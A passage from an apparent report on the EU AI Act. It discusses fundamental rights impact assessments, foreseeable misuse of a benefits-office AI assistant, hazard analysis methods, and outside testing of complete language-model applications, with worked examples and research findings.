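| Specific risks of harm to them | Possible inaccuracy | Wrongful refusal of rent support; drafts were wrong on 40 of 200 closed claims |
| How human oversight will work | A trained caseworker reviews every draft | Caseworkers have 15 minutes per claim; in a test they kept a right judgement against a wrong draft 10 times in 25 |
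| What happens if the harm occurs, including complaints | The usual complaints procedure applies | A senior official can reverse a refusal within ten days; the office suspends the assistant if over 5% of sampled refusals are wrong |

The answers in the middle column are vague but on topic, and an authority with hundreds of forms to read might accept them. Article 27 does not require the deployer to measure an error rate, test the oversight it describes, or consult claimants.

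The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system and notify the market surveillance authority of the results on an official template. It does not have to wait for approval. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on the provider's. It must update the information when it considers that something has changed. Article 27 does not require publication, but public authorities must enter a summary of the findings in the EU database when they register their use of a system.

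National governments may be able to demand more than Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the article sets a minimum, so authorities in member states can examine a system more rigorously before they use it. But the rules for providers are the same throughout the EU so that products can circulate freely.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

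The European Parliament and Council adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July. The rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready.

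The rules will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, whether or not their design changes. If the benefits office started using its assistant today and left the design alone, it could have more than three and a half years to comply. A bank that introduced a credit-scoring system today would have no deadline unless the design changed significantly. Providers of language models often release new versions, so much will depend on whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change.

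The amendment also changed how the rights assessment can draw on a data protection impact assessment. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already requires many deployers to write one when they process personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The earlier wording, on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, required the rights assessment to "complement" the data protection one. Deployers may now refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in, and the official template must allow for this. Article 27 makes the EU's AI Office responsible for the template but sets no date for it.

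Copying from another assessment will save time, but it could narrow what people look for. If the assistant gets the residence rule wrong, the office may unlawfully refuse someone even though it handles her personal data properly.

### How assessors describe their work

Because of the delay, no deployer has yet had to complete an assessment under Article 27. Evidence about how assessments work in practice therefore comes from people preparing for the duty or doing similar work under other laws.

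*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in December 2025, draws on interviews with providers, deployers and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. Many providers and deployers did not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. They were more familiar with data protection, and to some extent discrimination, than with other rights a system might affect.

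*The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) gives a more detailed account of the work. Between February and April 2025, the researchers interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries, most of them in Europe, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The group included lawyers, consultants, engineers and data protection officers. The researchers chose them for their experience with privacy and data protection assessments, the study's intended subject, but also asked about fundamental rights assessments. Five of the 26 had carried one out, 16 had not or were unfamiliar with them, and five did not say.

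Only two of the five named a method, and both meant the same Dutch government questionnaire, one using its Dutch initials and the other its English ones. One of the two, a senior privacy adviser in the Netherlands, said that "there is no accepted methodology" and was waiting for guidance from the AI Office and national authorities.

An official template might help, but the longer history of data protection assessments suggests that practice would still vary considerably. The GDPR has required these assessments since 2018 and specifies what they must contain, yet 14 of the 26 professionals used methods that they or their organisations had developed. Of the 24 who described their general approach, about half used or had seen a lightweight version, which some compared to ticking boxes, and 11 called their own approach detailed.

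They also did not agree on what makes an assessment good. Twelve of the 26 had no explicit criterion for judging whether a finished assessment was good enough. Nine looked at whether it identified risks and ways to reduce them, and nine at whether it was complete. A researcher in Belgium pointed out that a template can ensure that people enter the required information, but not that it is correct. An American privacy engineer said it was very hard to know how accurate the answers were without testing.

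Organisations usually answer a few preliminary questions to find out whether they need a full assessment. One consultant warned against asking just whether a project uses personal data, because a team can say no and avoid the rest of the work. It is harder for a team to say no when the question asks about specific data, such as names or fingerprints.

Scoring can also make very different risks look equivalent. Several interviewees rated the likelihood and severity of each risk, in some cases from 1 to 5, and one always multiplied the two. By that method, a near-certain but trivial delay in payment (5 × 1) and a very unlikely eviction (1 × 5) both score 5, though the eviction would do the claimant far more harm. One interviewee objected that harms and benefits fall on different people and cannot be compared in this way, and another said the scores do not provide meaningful precision.

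Of the 21 professionals who discussed involving the people at risk, 11 said that this seldom or never happened. Five consulted them, through surveys or focus groups for instance, and six consulted employee councils. Some cited cost or confidentiality as obstacles, and one said that clients saw no reason to include the people concerned. Leaving these people out weakens an assessment because they may know about problems that the staff filling in the form don't. A benefits claimant, for example, could report that the office's letters are incomprehensible or that nobody answers the appeals line.

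After an assessment, some of the professionals checked whether anyone had carried out the recommended measures, while others had little or no means of doing so. Six said that organisations do not review assessments after completing them. One consultant described finished documents that the client set aside and forgot.

The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and through introductions from other interviewees, so the proportions describe this group and not the profession. Professionals who volunteer for an hour's interview about impact assessments may also take them more seriously than most. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how assessments can go wrong than of how often they do. The researchers did not compare the accounts with the documents, and the interviews took place before the 2026 amendment.

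### What publication achieved in New York and Canada

Publishing assessments might help if secrecy is part of the problem. Of the 21 interviewees who discussed publication, ten said that organisations do not publish their assessments and five said that they do. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify applicants.

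The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio. Its effect depends on applicants, journalists and regulators finding the figures and reacting to them.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist a person's discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or has ignored the law.

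The city's enforcement did not resolve the uncertainty. The city department responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that state auditors had examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The audits that companies publish measure only selection and scoring rates, so even a complete set of reports would not show whether recruiters question a tool's ranking.

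Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions, and they must publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire in which each answer has a score, and the total places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The benefits office could not just write "possible inaccuracy" on this form, because it would have to choose among set answers about how serious and how reversible the effects might be.

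But departments score themselves, and one that earns at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards may deduct 15% from its impact score. That is enough to move a system that starts at 55% from the third level to the second, so a department's own answers can remove the requirement for a human decision. Outsiders can at least see those answers and dispute them.

### Questions for a recruitment system

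A set of questions written for one kind of application may be more useful than a general form. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to develop one for language models used in hiring (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). It turns the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, documentation, oversight and accuracy, into questions that a team can answer about its own system. The questions are meant for providers, which include employers that build a recruitment tool on a purchased model.

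The list deals with a process in five stages. Software extracts information from a résumé and a job description, converts both into numbers that it can compare, scores the match and produces a shortlist. Recruiters then make the decision. Going stage by stage makes it easier to ask questions that have definite answers. A private employer could use the same stages for an assessment of its own, even though Article 27 does not oblige it to write one:

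- In a sample of 100 résumés, how many qualifications did the software miss or invent?
- How far does a candidate's score fall when someone removes a required qualification from the résumé?
- Does the preferred candidate change when the tool sees the same two résumés in the opposite order?
- How many people below the cut-off did a recruiter look at, and how many of those did she move up?
- Can a recruiter see which part of the résumé led to a low score?

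Answering the second and third questions would have exposed the faults that Roy and colleagues found when they tested résumé screening. The fourth question is about what recruiters do, so the employer has to answer it from its own records, regardless of what the supplier has documented.

The employer may be unable to answer some of an assessment's questions. Punzi and colleagues chose to study third-party models because these are the hardest case. The company that builds the recruitment tool is responsible for its compliance but may not get the necessary technical information from the company that trained the model. The employer then has less information for overseeing the tool, which in turn affects the applicant. One of the professionals in the interview study similarly said that deployers have to write rights assessments but may have little power to fix the problems they find in a more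 powerful company's product. A useful assessment should therefore record which questions the supplier could not or would not answer, since a few unanswered questions about a scoring model may be a better reason not to buy it than any risk rating.

The list is still a proposal. Practitioners took part in developing it, so its questions are more likely to suit real work, but Punzi and colleagues leave empirical and quantitative evaluation to future research. It is not yet known whether teams that use the list build fairer tools or find more faults.

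### Paperwork, or a record that others can test

Critics of impact assessments say that they become paperwork, and much in the interviews supports this. Organisations did the assessments after making the important choices, concentrated on risks to themselves, and had nobody to follow up. Seven of the 26 professionals complained of weak enforcement by data protection authorities, and nine saw the assessments as a burden. Several expected new duties under the AI Act to add to that burden, and one spoke of "assessment fatigue". A deployer with four forms to complete for one assistant has an incentive to copy answers from one form to the next.

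The form could also make matters worse. A manager who has signed a statement that "a trained caseworker reviews every draft" may feel that the office has dealt with over-reliance, and refuse the caseworkers' request for more time.

Defenders can reply that an assessment commits the deployer to statements that other people can check. The Dutch privacy adviser in the study by Wairimu and colleagues described assessing cloud companies' products without acting for any single customer, which makes it possible to identify common risks and negotiate over them. The written assessment mattered in this case because someone had the power and money to test it. The negotiators had used their institutional weight to obtain audit rights, so independent auditors could check, for example, whether a supplier deleted data when it had agreed to.

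The AI Act provides a weaker version of that power. Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents created under the Act if they need them for their work. They must ask the market surveillance authority, which must request the documents from the deployer if necessary. Article 77 does not give claimants or researchers this right, but they can read the summaries that public authorities put in the EU database.

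The reply is persuasive only if the assessment contains something to test. A promise of "appropriate oversight" is too vague for any later finding to contradict. If the benefits office writes that caseworkers have 15 minutes for each claim, an equality body can compare this with the logs. If the logs show caseworkers approving drafts after 40 seconds, the office can no longer argue that it planned for reviews that short, though the assessment's writers may not have intended it to be used this way.

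Such a comparison would still not show how many of the approved drafts were wrong, or whether the office would have treated claimants any worse without an assessment. Research on privacy assessments has not answered the equivalent question. Wairimu and colleagues cite an earlier review that found contradictory results among studies of how those assessments work in practice. To find out, researchers would need to track the decisions themselves, ideally comparing offices that wrote a serious assessment with similar offices that did not.

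## Predicting how people will misuse an application

To describe a risk precisely enough for someone to test, the benefits office has to predict how its caseworkers will use the assistant under pressure. They might ask it questions that its designers never planned for, or send out its drafts without reading them. Makers of cars and factory machines have had to predict similar misuse for decades, and the EU AI Act borrows some of its wording from the rules for machines.

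### Misuse in product law and in research on automation

*Larsen v. General Motors*, decided by a US appeals court in 1968, concerned a head-on collision that thrust the steering mechanism of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. The company argued that collisions are not an intended use of a car. The court held that they are still a foreseeable result of ordinary driving, and that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to design for them.

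European law came to a similar position. Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, whether a product is defective depends partly on how people could reasonably be expected to use it. The 2006 Machinery Directive defined "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that is not intended in the instructions but may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a worker might reach past a guard to free a jammed part because stopping the machine would delay her by ten minutes. She means no harm, and anyone who had watched people run such a machine could have predicted what she did.

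The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley drew related distinctions in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They defined use as voluntarily switching automation on or off, misuse as relying on it too much, and disuse as neglecting it, which often follows too many false alarms. Abuse was automating a job without due regard for how the people left in it would perform. Designers and managers commit this kind of abuse, and it need not involve malice. If the benefits office doubled every caseworker's quota because the assistant writes quickly, that would be abuse, and caseworkers who then left drafts unread would be misusing the assistant.

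Parasuraman and Riley also listed workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation. An auditor trying to predict misuse should therefore ask about quotas and deadlines before asking about anyone's character. The AI Act's definition of misuse is wider than theirs in one way, because it includes every foreseeable use outside the intended purpose. But it leaves out disuse, so a caseworker who ignores the assistant altogether is not misusing it under the Act, even if this harms claimants.

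### Who has to make the prediction

The definition in Article 3(13), on the European Commission's page of definitions, also covers misuse that results from interaction with other systems. That could include a fraud-detection program that starts processing the assistant's summaries as if a caseworker had written them. The Act's preamble keeps the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour" from machinery law. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 65*, providers should cover uses outside the instructions that may result from such behaviour, given the characteristics of the particular system.

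The duty falls mainly on the provider of a high-risk system. *Article 9*, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and evaluate those that may emerge under foreseeable misuse. It is less clear what the provider must do about the misuse risks. One paragraph ties the required measures to the risks of intended use, but a later one requires the provider to reduce the risks it has evaluated as far as technically feasible. Recital 65 also refers to mitigating misuse.

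In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann reads the Act as requiring providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse and to apply measures that reflect the state of the art. That is probably the better reading, but the testing rules in Article 9 mention only the intended purpose, so a provider might assess misuse on paper without testing the application for it.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13* page, the provider's instructions for use must also describe any known or foreseeable misuse that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. For the benefits assistant, a useful entry might warn that staff with heavy caseloads may send drafts without opening the file, and that drafts are least reliable for claimants with several employers.

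But the provider may never have seen the office. Under Article 9, it must consider the training it can expect of the deployer and the presumable context of use. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and a provider cannot change a caseworker's quota. Recital 65 encourages but does not require the provider to offer special training against misuse.

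The deployer knows about the quotas. Yet if it has to write a rights assessment, it must describe the processes in which it will use the system "in line with its intended purpose". It must consider the provider's warnings when it lists the risks of harm, but read literally, the Act does not require the deployer to describe how its own staff might depart from that purpose.

Providers also have no official standard to work from. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk systems. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

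### When misuse becomes a new purpose

A caseworker who uses an ordinary office chatbot to decide whether a claimant qualifies is misusing it, but if the whole office does so with management's approval, the office may have become the chatbot's provider. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, the original supplier then no longer counts as the provider of that system. The Act sets no threshold between the two cases. Because the supplier's documents define the intended purpose, it is hard to say exactly what a deployer has to do to change that purpose.

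*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes how gradually people's use of an application can change. In one example, a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees. Human resources staff still rank applicants by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise résumés, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills and degrees. In another, university lecturers use the same kind of tool to write model answers, then mark students' work against them.

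Schnurr considers it unclear whether either organisation has become a provider, and warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. Microsoft, which sells general assistants and so has an interest in where the threshold falls, was among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would place more of the burden on providers. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if the provider's materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. For example, a brochure showing a caseworker with a claim on her screen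 could undermine an exclusion of that use. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 when it published the draft in May.

*Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also includes examples similar to the benefits office. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's application is high-risk. One that supplies facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, can be exempt. So can one that summarises medical reports, if the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding.

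A caseworker can cross this line just by asking whether the claimant is old enough instead of how old she is. The exemption for summaries also depends on caseworkers doing the reading they are most likely to skip when busy.

### Four kinds of misuse

The table separates misuse by its cause.

| Kind | Example at the benefits office | A control aimed at the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Honest use beyond the application's scope | A caseworker asks whether a claimant's heart condition prevents her from working | The assistant declines medical questions and names the office's medical adviser |
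| Acting on output without the intended check | A caseworker pastes a draft refusal into the decision letter without opening the file | Fewer claims per caseworker, or a draft that she cannot send as it stands |
| The organisation's drift into new uses | Managers start using the summaries to choose claimants for fraud checks | A named manager must approve each new use in writing |
| Deliberate abuse | Someone submits a document written to sway the recommendation | Outside testing, and limits on what the assistant can see and do |

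A warning may help a caseworker who does not know that medical questions are out of scope. It will do little to help a colleague who knows she should open the file but has four minutes for the whole claim, and it will not stop someone who is misusing the application on purpose.

Drift is easy to miss because each change can look like routine administration. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its human resources department later uses the software on employees who want promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews of a kind nobody had tested it on, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr thinks that, unless the original assessment had anticipated these changes, they would probably count as a "substantial modification", which would make the retailer also a provider.

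The answer is less certain if the department only lowers the shortlist cut-off, or uses the software for all its vacancies. Each of these cases can arise without anyone breaking a rule, so an auditor who asks users about their mistakes may miss the problem. She would do better to compare the purposes in the original contract with a month of actual requests.

### Two methods from safety engineering

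In failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military set out in a 1949 procedure, analysts list how each part of a system or step of a process could fail, what might cause the failure and what would follow. They often score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. At the benefits office, one entry might be that a caseworker skips the file because of her quota, and the office sends out a wrong refusal. The method is fairly easy to learn and makes people go through every step, but its scores have the same weakness as the multiplied ratings in impact assessments.

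Systems-theoretic process analysis, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the losses an organisation wants to prevent, such as an eviction after a wrongful refusal. The analysts draw a diagram of the people and software that control the process, with the instructions that pass down and the information that comes back. For each action, they ask what would happen if someone

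- failed to take it,
- took it when it was unsafe,
- took it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stopped it too soon or kept it up too long.

They then look for why this might happen. A caseworker may send a wrong refusal because she believes the assistant has read every document, when it received only the first five. Her manager may see how many letters go out each week but not how many refusals claimants overturn on appeal, so he has no reason to think the quota is too high.

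The second method is more useful where every component works as designed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery, and a program on the ward uses the score to set how sensitive its alarms are. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients. The ward program now receives scores unlike those its makers validated it on, so its warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Analysts who checked the programs one at a time might pass both, but if they had drawn the flow of information, they would have a reason to check how the update affects the alarms. The second method takes more time and skill, though, and it doesn't rank the hazards, so an office with a long list of them still needs a way to decide where to start.

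Researchers have begun to apply these methods to generative AI. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied both methods to text-to-image models and found social and ethical hazards by examining how models, users and development teams interact. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Mylius applied the systems-theoretic method to a published scenario about a language-model agent inside an AI company, and concluded that it can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. Both papers demonstrate a method, and neither compared the hazards it listed with what a workforce later did.

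### The benefits office, step by step

An office without safety engineers can borrow from both methods.

1. Describe the real workflow. The auditor watches caseworkers for several days, including a busy one, because the manual describes a process with no queue.
2. List who is under what pressure. Caseworkers have a weekly target, managers have a backlog to explain, and claimants have rent due.
3. Vary each step. Someone skips it, the wrong person does it, or someone does it with information missing.
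4. Rate severity and likelihood separately, and write down the reason for each rating.
5. Choose a control.
6. Name the sign that would show the prediction wrong, and the person who will look for it.

The third step could produce a table like this.

| Step in the workflow | Someone skips it | The wrong person does it | Information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the claimant's documents | The draft relies on the form alone | A temporary clerk files them under another claimant | The second page of a payslip is absent |
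| Read the file | The caseworker decides from the draft | A trainee reads it for her | She does not know that a letter arrived yesterday |
| Compare the draft with the file | Errors go through | A colleague who has not seen the file approves the draft | The draft does not show which rule it applied |
| Send the decision letter | The claimant waits without rent support | A clerk sends a batch of unapproved drafts | The letter gives no reasons, so the claimant cannot answer them |

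Many of these will turn out to be rare or easy to correct. The office should worry most about overloaded caseworkers who paste drafts into decision letters without reading the file, and it can estimate before launch how likely this is. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that review becomes nominal when the items persistently need more time than reviewers have. Checking 200 claims a week at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours. If the caseworkers have only 30 hours, they can properly check 60% of the drafts or spend nine minutes on each.

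Naito has not calibrated the formula on any institution, but cites patent-office research that supports the general idea. When promotion left examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

The severity depends on the errors that caseworkers miss. Suppose, as before, that 40 of the 200 drafts are wrong and a proper check finds six errors in ten. Caseworkers who check every draft then catch 24 errors and miss 16, while those who check only 60% of the drafts catch about 14 and miss about 26. The ten extra errors missed each week could include refusals that cause people to lose their homes.

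Article 9 puts design changes first, then other safeguards, then information and training, and the office can choose its controls in the same order. The assistant could produce a list of facts with page references instead of finished prose, so caseworkers would have no letter to paste. It could draft only approvals, leaving caseworkers to write every refusal themselves. Or the office could release only as many drafts each day as caseworkers have time to check, which is close to the cap on admitted work that Naito recommends. Hiring would also help, but if the workload grew by 30% a year, doubling the staff once would delay the overload by only 2.6 years, by Naito's formula.

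People will misuse these controls in predictable ways too. Caseworkers may keep an old letter and change the name. If only refusals take effort to write, a caseworker short of time may approve claims that she should refuse. If the office makes caseworkers enter a provisional decision before the draft appears, some will enter "grant" every time to get past the screen. The auditor should therefore test each control with the same variations as the original steps.

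The office also has to state its prediction in a form that could turn out wrong. It might write down before launch that in weeks with more than 180 claims, caseworkers will send over a quarter of their letters without opening the file. If the logs show that caseworkers opened the file nearly every time in those weeks, the prediction was wrong, though they may have opened files without reading them. The number of corrections would be a poor measure, because in the example it drops from 24 to about 14 a week as checking gets worse, and a manager could easily mistake that for an improvement in the assistant.

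### Whether the list ever ends

The possible misuses of a language model, considered apart from any application, are practically endless, because the model will attempt almost anything a person can type. Any list of them therefore mostly reflects the imagination of whoever wrote it.

The benefits office has a smaller problem because it has a few kinds of user, a limited set of documents and one main decision to make. It is trying to prevent a handful of outcomes, such as a wrong refusal or the exposure of someone's medical records. A caseworker who asks the assistant for a birthday poem is using it outside its purpose, but that leads to none of these outcomes. The analysts need to consider only the ways these outcomes could come about, and most of those involve steps they can monitor.

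This reply is weaker for a general assistant that a company gives to every employee, although the company can still analyse its use one department at a time. It is even weaker for agents, which plan and carry out tasks with other software. Schnurr points out that an agent connected to an organisation's systems may contribute to a high-risk purpose that nobody chose for it. In that case the analysts can no longer tell from the workflow which step comes next, and the office may have to limit which files and programs the agent can reach. The provider of a public chatbot has the hardest task, because it knows little about the setting where each person uses the answers.

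### How good the predictions are

Two careful teams can list very different failures for the same process. For *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two groups of London hospital staff separately analyse how patients receive two antibiotics. Fewer than one in five of the failures the groups identified appeared on both lists. A hazard can be real even if only one team spots it, so both lists may still be useful, but the result suggests that one team working alone will miss many hazards.

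The tests that AI companies choose to run show what misuse they expect. Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, reviewed ten self-audits that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had published with their models. They found 23 evaluations of social bias and discrimination, 14 of which used public benchmarks. To varying extents, 17 of the 23 assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased answer or started from openly harmful material. Real uses in education, creative work and public policy were absent.

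One of the tests describes two pupils, Nancy and Donald, who stay behind after a maths class, and asks which of them is bad at maths. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A teacher is more likely to ask for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one than to ask that question. Shieh and Monroe-White quote a model's response to such a request, in which John is the star and Maria, who recently moved from Mexico, is struggling. The request was innocent and an ordinary use of the product, so auditors looking only for hostile users would not have tested it.

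The review covers only tests of bias, in documents from 2022 to 2024, and the companies may have run other tests that they did not publish. It is evidence of what providers looked for, but it cannot show how often ordinary users or the people they wrote about were harmed. To measure how accurate a prediction is, someone has to record it before launch and compare it with what users then do. Within a few months, the benefits office could check its own forecast about busy weeks this way, using its logs and a sample of letters that a second caseworker has checked against the files.

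## Tests of the whole application by outside testers

Before it launches the assistant, the benefits office can ask an outside firm to look for faults. The people who built the assistant will probably test it with the questions they had in mind when they designed it, and an outsider may ask different ones. Singapore and the United States reported in 2025 on pilots in which outsiders tested complete applications.

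### What happens between the question and the answer

When a caseworker types "Is this claimant entitled to rent support?", the model receives more than that question. The office's software adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions such as "be brief and cite the rule". A search program adds passages from the handbook, and a memory function may add what the caseworker asked yesterday. After the model answers, a filter may delete part of the text. Neumann and Singh argued in *Caught in the Cascade* (2025) that audits were missing these middle layers because auditors looked either at the model or at the finished product.

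Suppose the search program retrieves last year's income limit. The model applies the limit correctly and includes a warning that the figure is a year old, but a filter that shortens long answers removes the warning. The caseworker then reads a confident refusal based on the wrong figure. Testing the model alone would reveal no fault, and the filter might also pass when tested alone.

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a company's support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A classifier from another supplier labels the conversation a mental health crisis, and the model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The exchange leads to a formal report on the employee, who had only mentioned a stressful week.

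Different companies may control these components, and each usually sees only its own. If the assistant's search program and filter came from two suppliers, neither could see how the warning disappeared, and the model's provider would see neither the handbook nor the letter to the claimant. They could all deny responsibility in good faith. A supplier can also change or withdraw its component after the test. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe how the Argentine company Belo lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form.

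Research on testing such combinations is young. Davis and her co-authors screened 4,259 documents gathered in late 2024 and found 58 on audits that focus on how components are integrated. About two-thirds proposed a new method instead of applying an existing one. The review also cites a count of responsible-AI measures, of which 57.3% targeted the model and 3% the full system. Aviation has had such audits since the 1960s, and its independent auditors must test the whole system for faults that arise only when its components are combined.

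Neumann and Singh's argument about cascades is conceptual, and they do not measure how often combinations of components cause faults. A test of the finished application would also catch the wrong income limit, whichever component caused it. But the tester might not be able to explain the error, and she would have tested only the combination in use that day. Five components with three versions each can form 243 combinations. If the office records what passes from one component to the next, it can at least trace any failure it finds.

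### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), it brought together 17 deployers and 16 specialist testing firms from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions. The pilot had five ground rules:

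- The application had to use at least one language model or a model that also handles images or sound.
- It had to be in use or intended for use, which excluded mere demonstrations.
- The work had to consist of technical tests, not checks on whether the organisation had followed procedures.
- The testers had to examine the application and not just the underlying model.
- The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

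Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccuracy was a priority in 15 of the 17 cases, and harmful content and breaches of rules specific to the use were priorities in nine each. Over-reliance was not among the eight categories of risk in the results, even though 12 of the applications had a person in the workflow who could in principle catch errors. The third ground rule may partly explain this, because a technical test can measure how often a summary is wrong without involving anyone who reads the summaries at work.

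Testers rarely found a ready-made benchmark that suited an application. In ten cases they simulated unusual situations, in nine they used data specific to the application, and in seven they tried to make the application fail.

The organisers did not ask to see the test results, which may have made companies more willing to take part. The pilot is therefore evidence about how companies test applications, not about how well the applications work.

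### A hospital's summaries

Changi General Hospital built an application that reads colonoscopy and laboratory reports, extracts facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should be examined again. The hospital hoped to use it widely without having staff check every summary. The consulting firm SoftServe tested it on about 100 anonymised past reports for which specialists had recorded the right answers (AI Verify Foundation, *Medical Report Summarisation*, 2025).

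SoftServe compared eight extracted facts with the specialists' versions, then separately compared the recommendations. It also wrote the medical guidelines as computer rules to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted.

Sometimes the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong. For example, the application might count one small polyp when there are two, in a case where the guidelines set the same interval for either number. A test of only the final recommendation would record a success, but the same mistake could matter for another patient, whose extra polyp might call for an earlier examination. An auditor at the benefits office should therefore check the income, dates and household size in each draft as well as the recommendation.

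The test itself had faults, because SoftServe's rules did not cover some unusual cases. It was also small. If an application is right on 95 of 100 reports, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 89% to 98%. If it is right on 950 of 1,000, the interval is 93% to 96%. SoftServe suggested using about 1,000 examples to estimate accuracy in real use.

SoftServe also recommended sending uncertain cases to a person and showing the source text beside each extracted fact, so that a clinician could check a polyp's size, for example, without searching the report. These changes could make the output easier to check, but the pilot did not test whether clinicians would catch more errors with them. The work took the hospital and SoftServe about 30 hours, which suggests that even a modest organisation could run a test of this size.

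### An insurer's chatbot

The testing firm Verify AI had much less access when it examined an insurer's public chatbot on road safety. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot*, the testers saw only the final answers. They did not know which model the chatbot used, what instructions it had, or which passages it retrieved from the 200-page document behind its advice.

Verify AI divided the document into pieces and had a language model write questions about each. It then checked whether the chatbot's answers agreed with the text and cited the right part. The testers used 10,000 of these questions, 100,000 questions on driving that the document might not cover, and 50,000 attempts to provoke a failure. The paid models that wrote the tests cost less than £1,000, and the testers spent about 38 hours on the work.

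Many of the apparent errors were refusals to answer legitimate questions. Suppose a chatbot for drivers answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, refuses 20 and gets 10 wrong. Its overall failure rate is 30%, but only 12.5% of the answers it gives are wrong. A wrong answer about stopping on a motorway could kill a driver, whereas after a refusal he would have to look for advice elsewhere.

A chatbot that refused every request would pass a test that looked only for harmful answers. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes tests of Changi Airport's visitor chatbot in which one firm tried to provoke harmful answers and another sent simulated questions from ordinary travellers. The tests also measured how often the chatbot refused requests it should have answered.

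Verify AI found that the road-safety chatbot often made things up, but the testers had trouble verifying these cases and finding their causes. Without the retrieved passages, a tester cannot tell whether the search program found the wrong text or the model ignored the right text. Under the three-layered proposal, access to inputs and outputs is largely sufficient for an application audit. This case suggests that such access may be enough to detect many faults but not to work out who should repair them.

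### When one model grades another

The 160,000 answers were too many for people to read, so Verify AI used language models to grade nearly all of them. This has become common practice. In the Singapore pilot, human review and grading by a language model were the two most widely used methods, each appearing in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases.

A grader's mistakes can distort the result badly when real errors are rare. Suppose 5% of an application's answers are wrong, and the grading model catches 80% of those but also rejects 5% of the right answers. The apparent error rate is then

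0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%,

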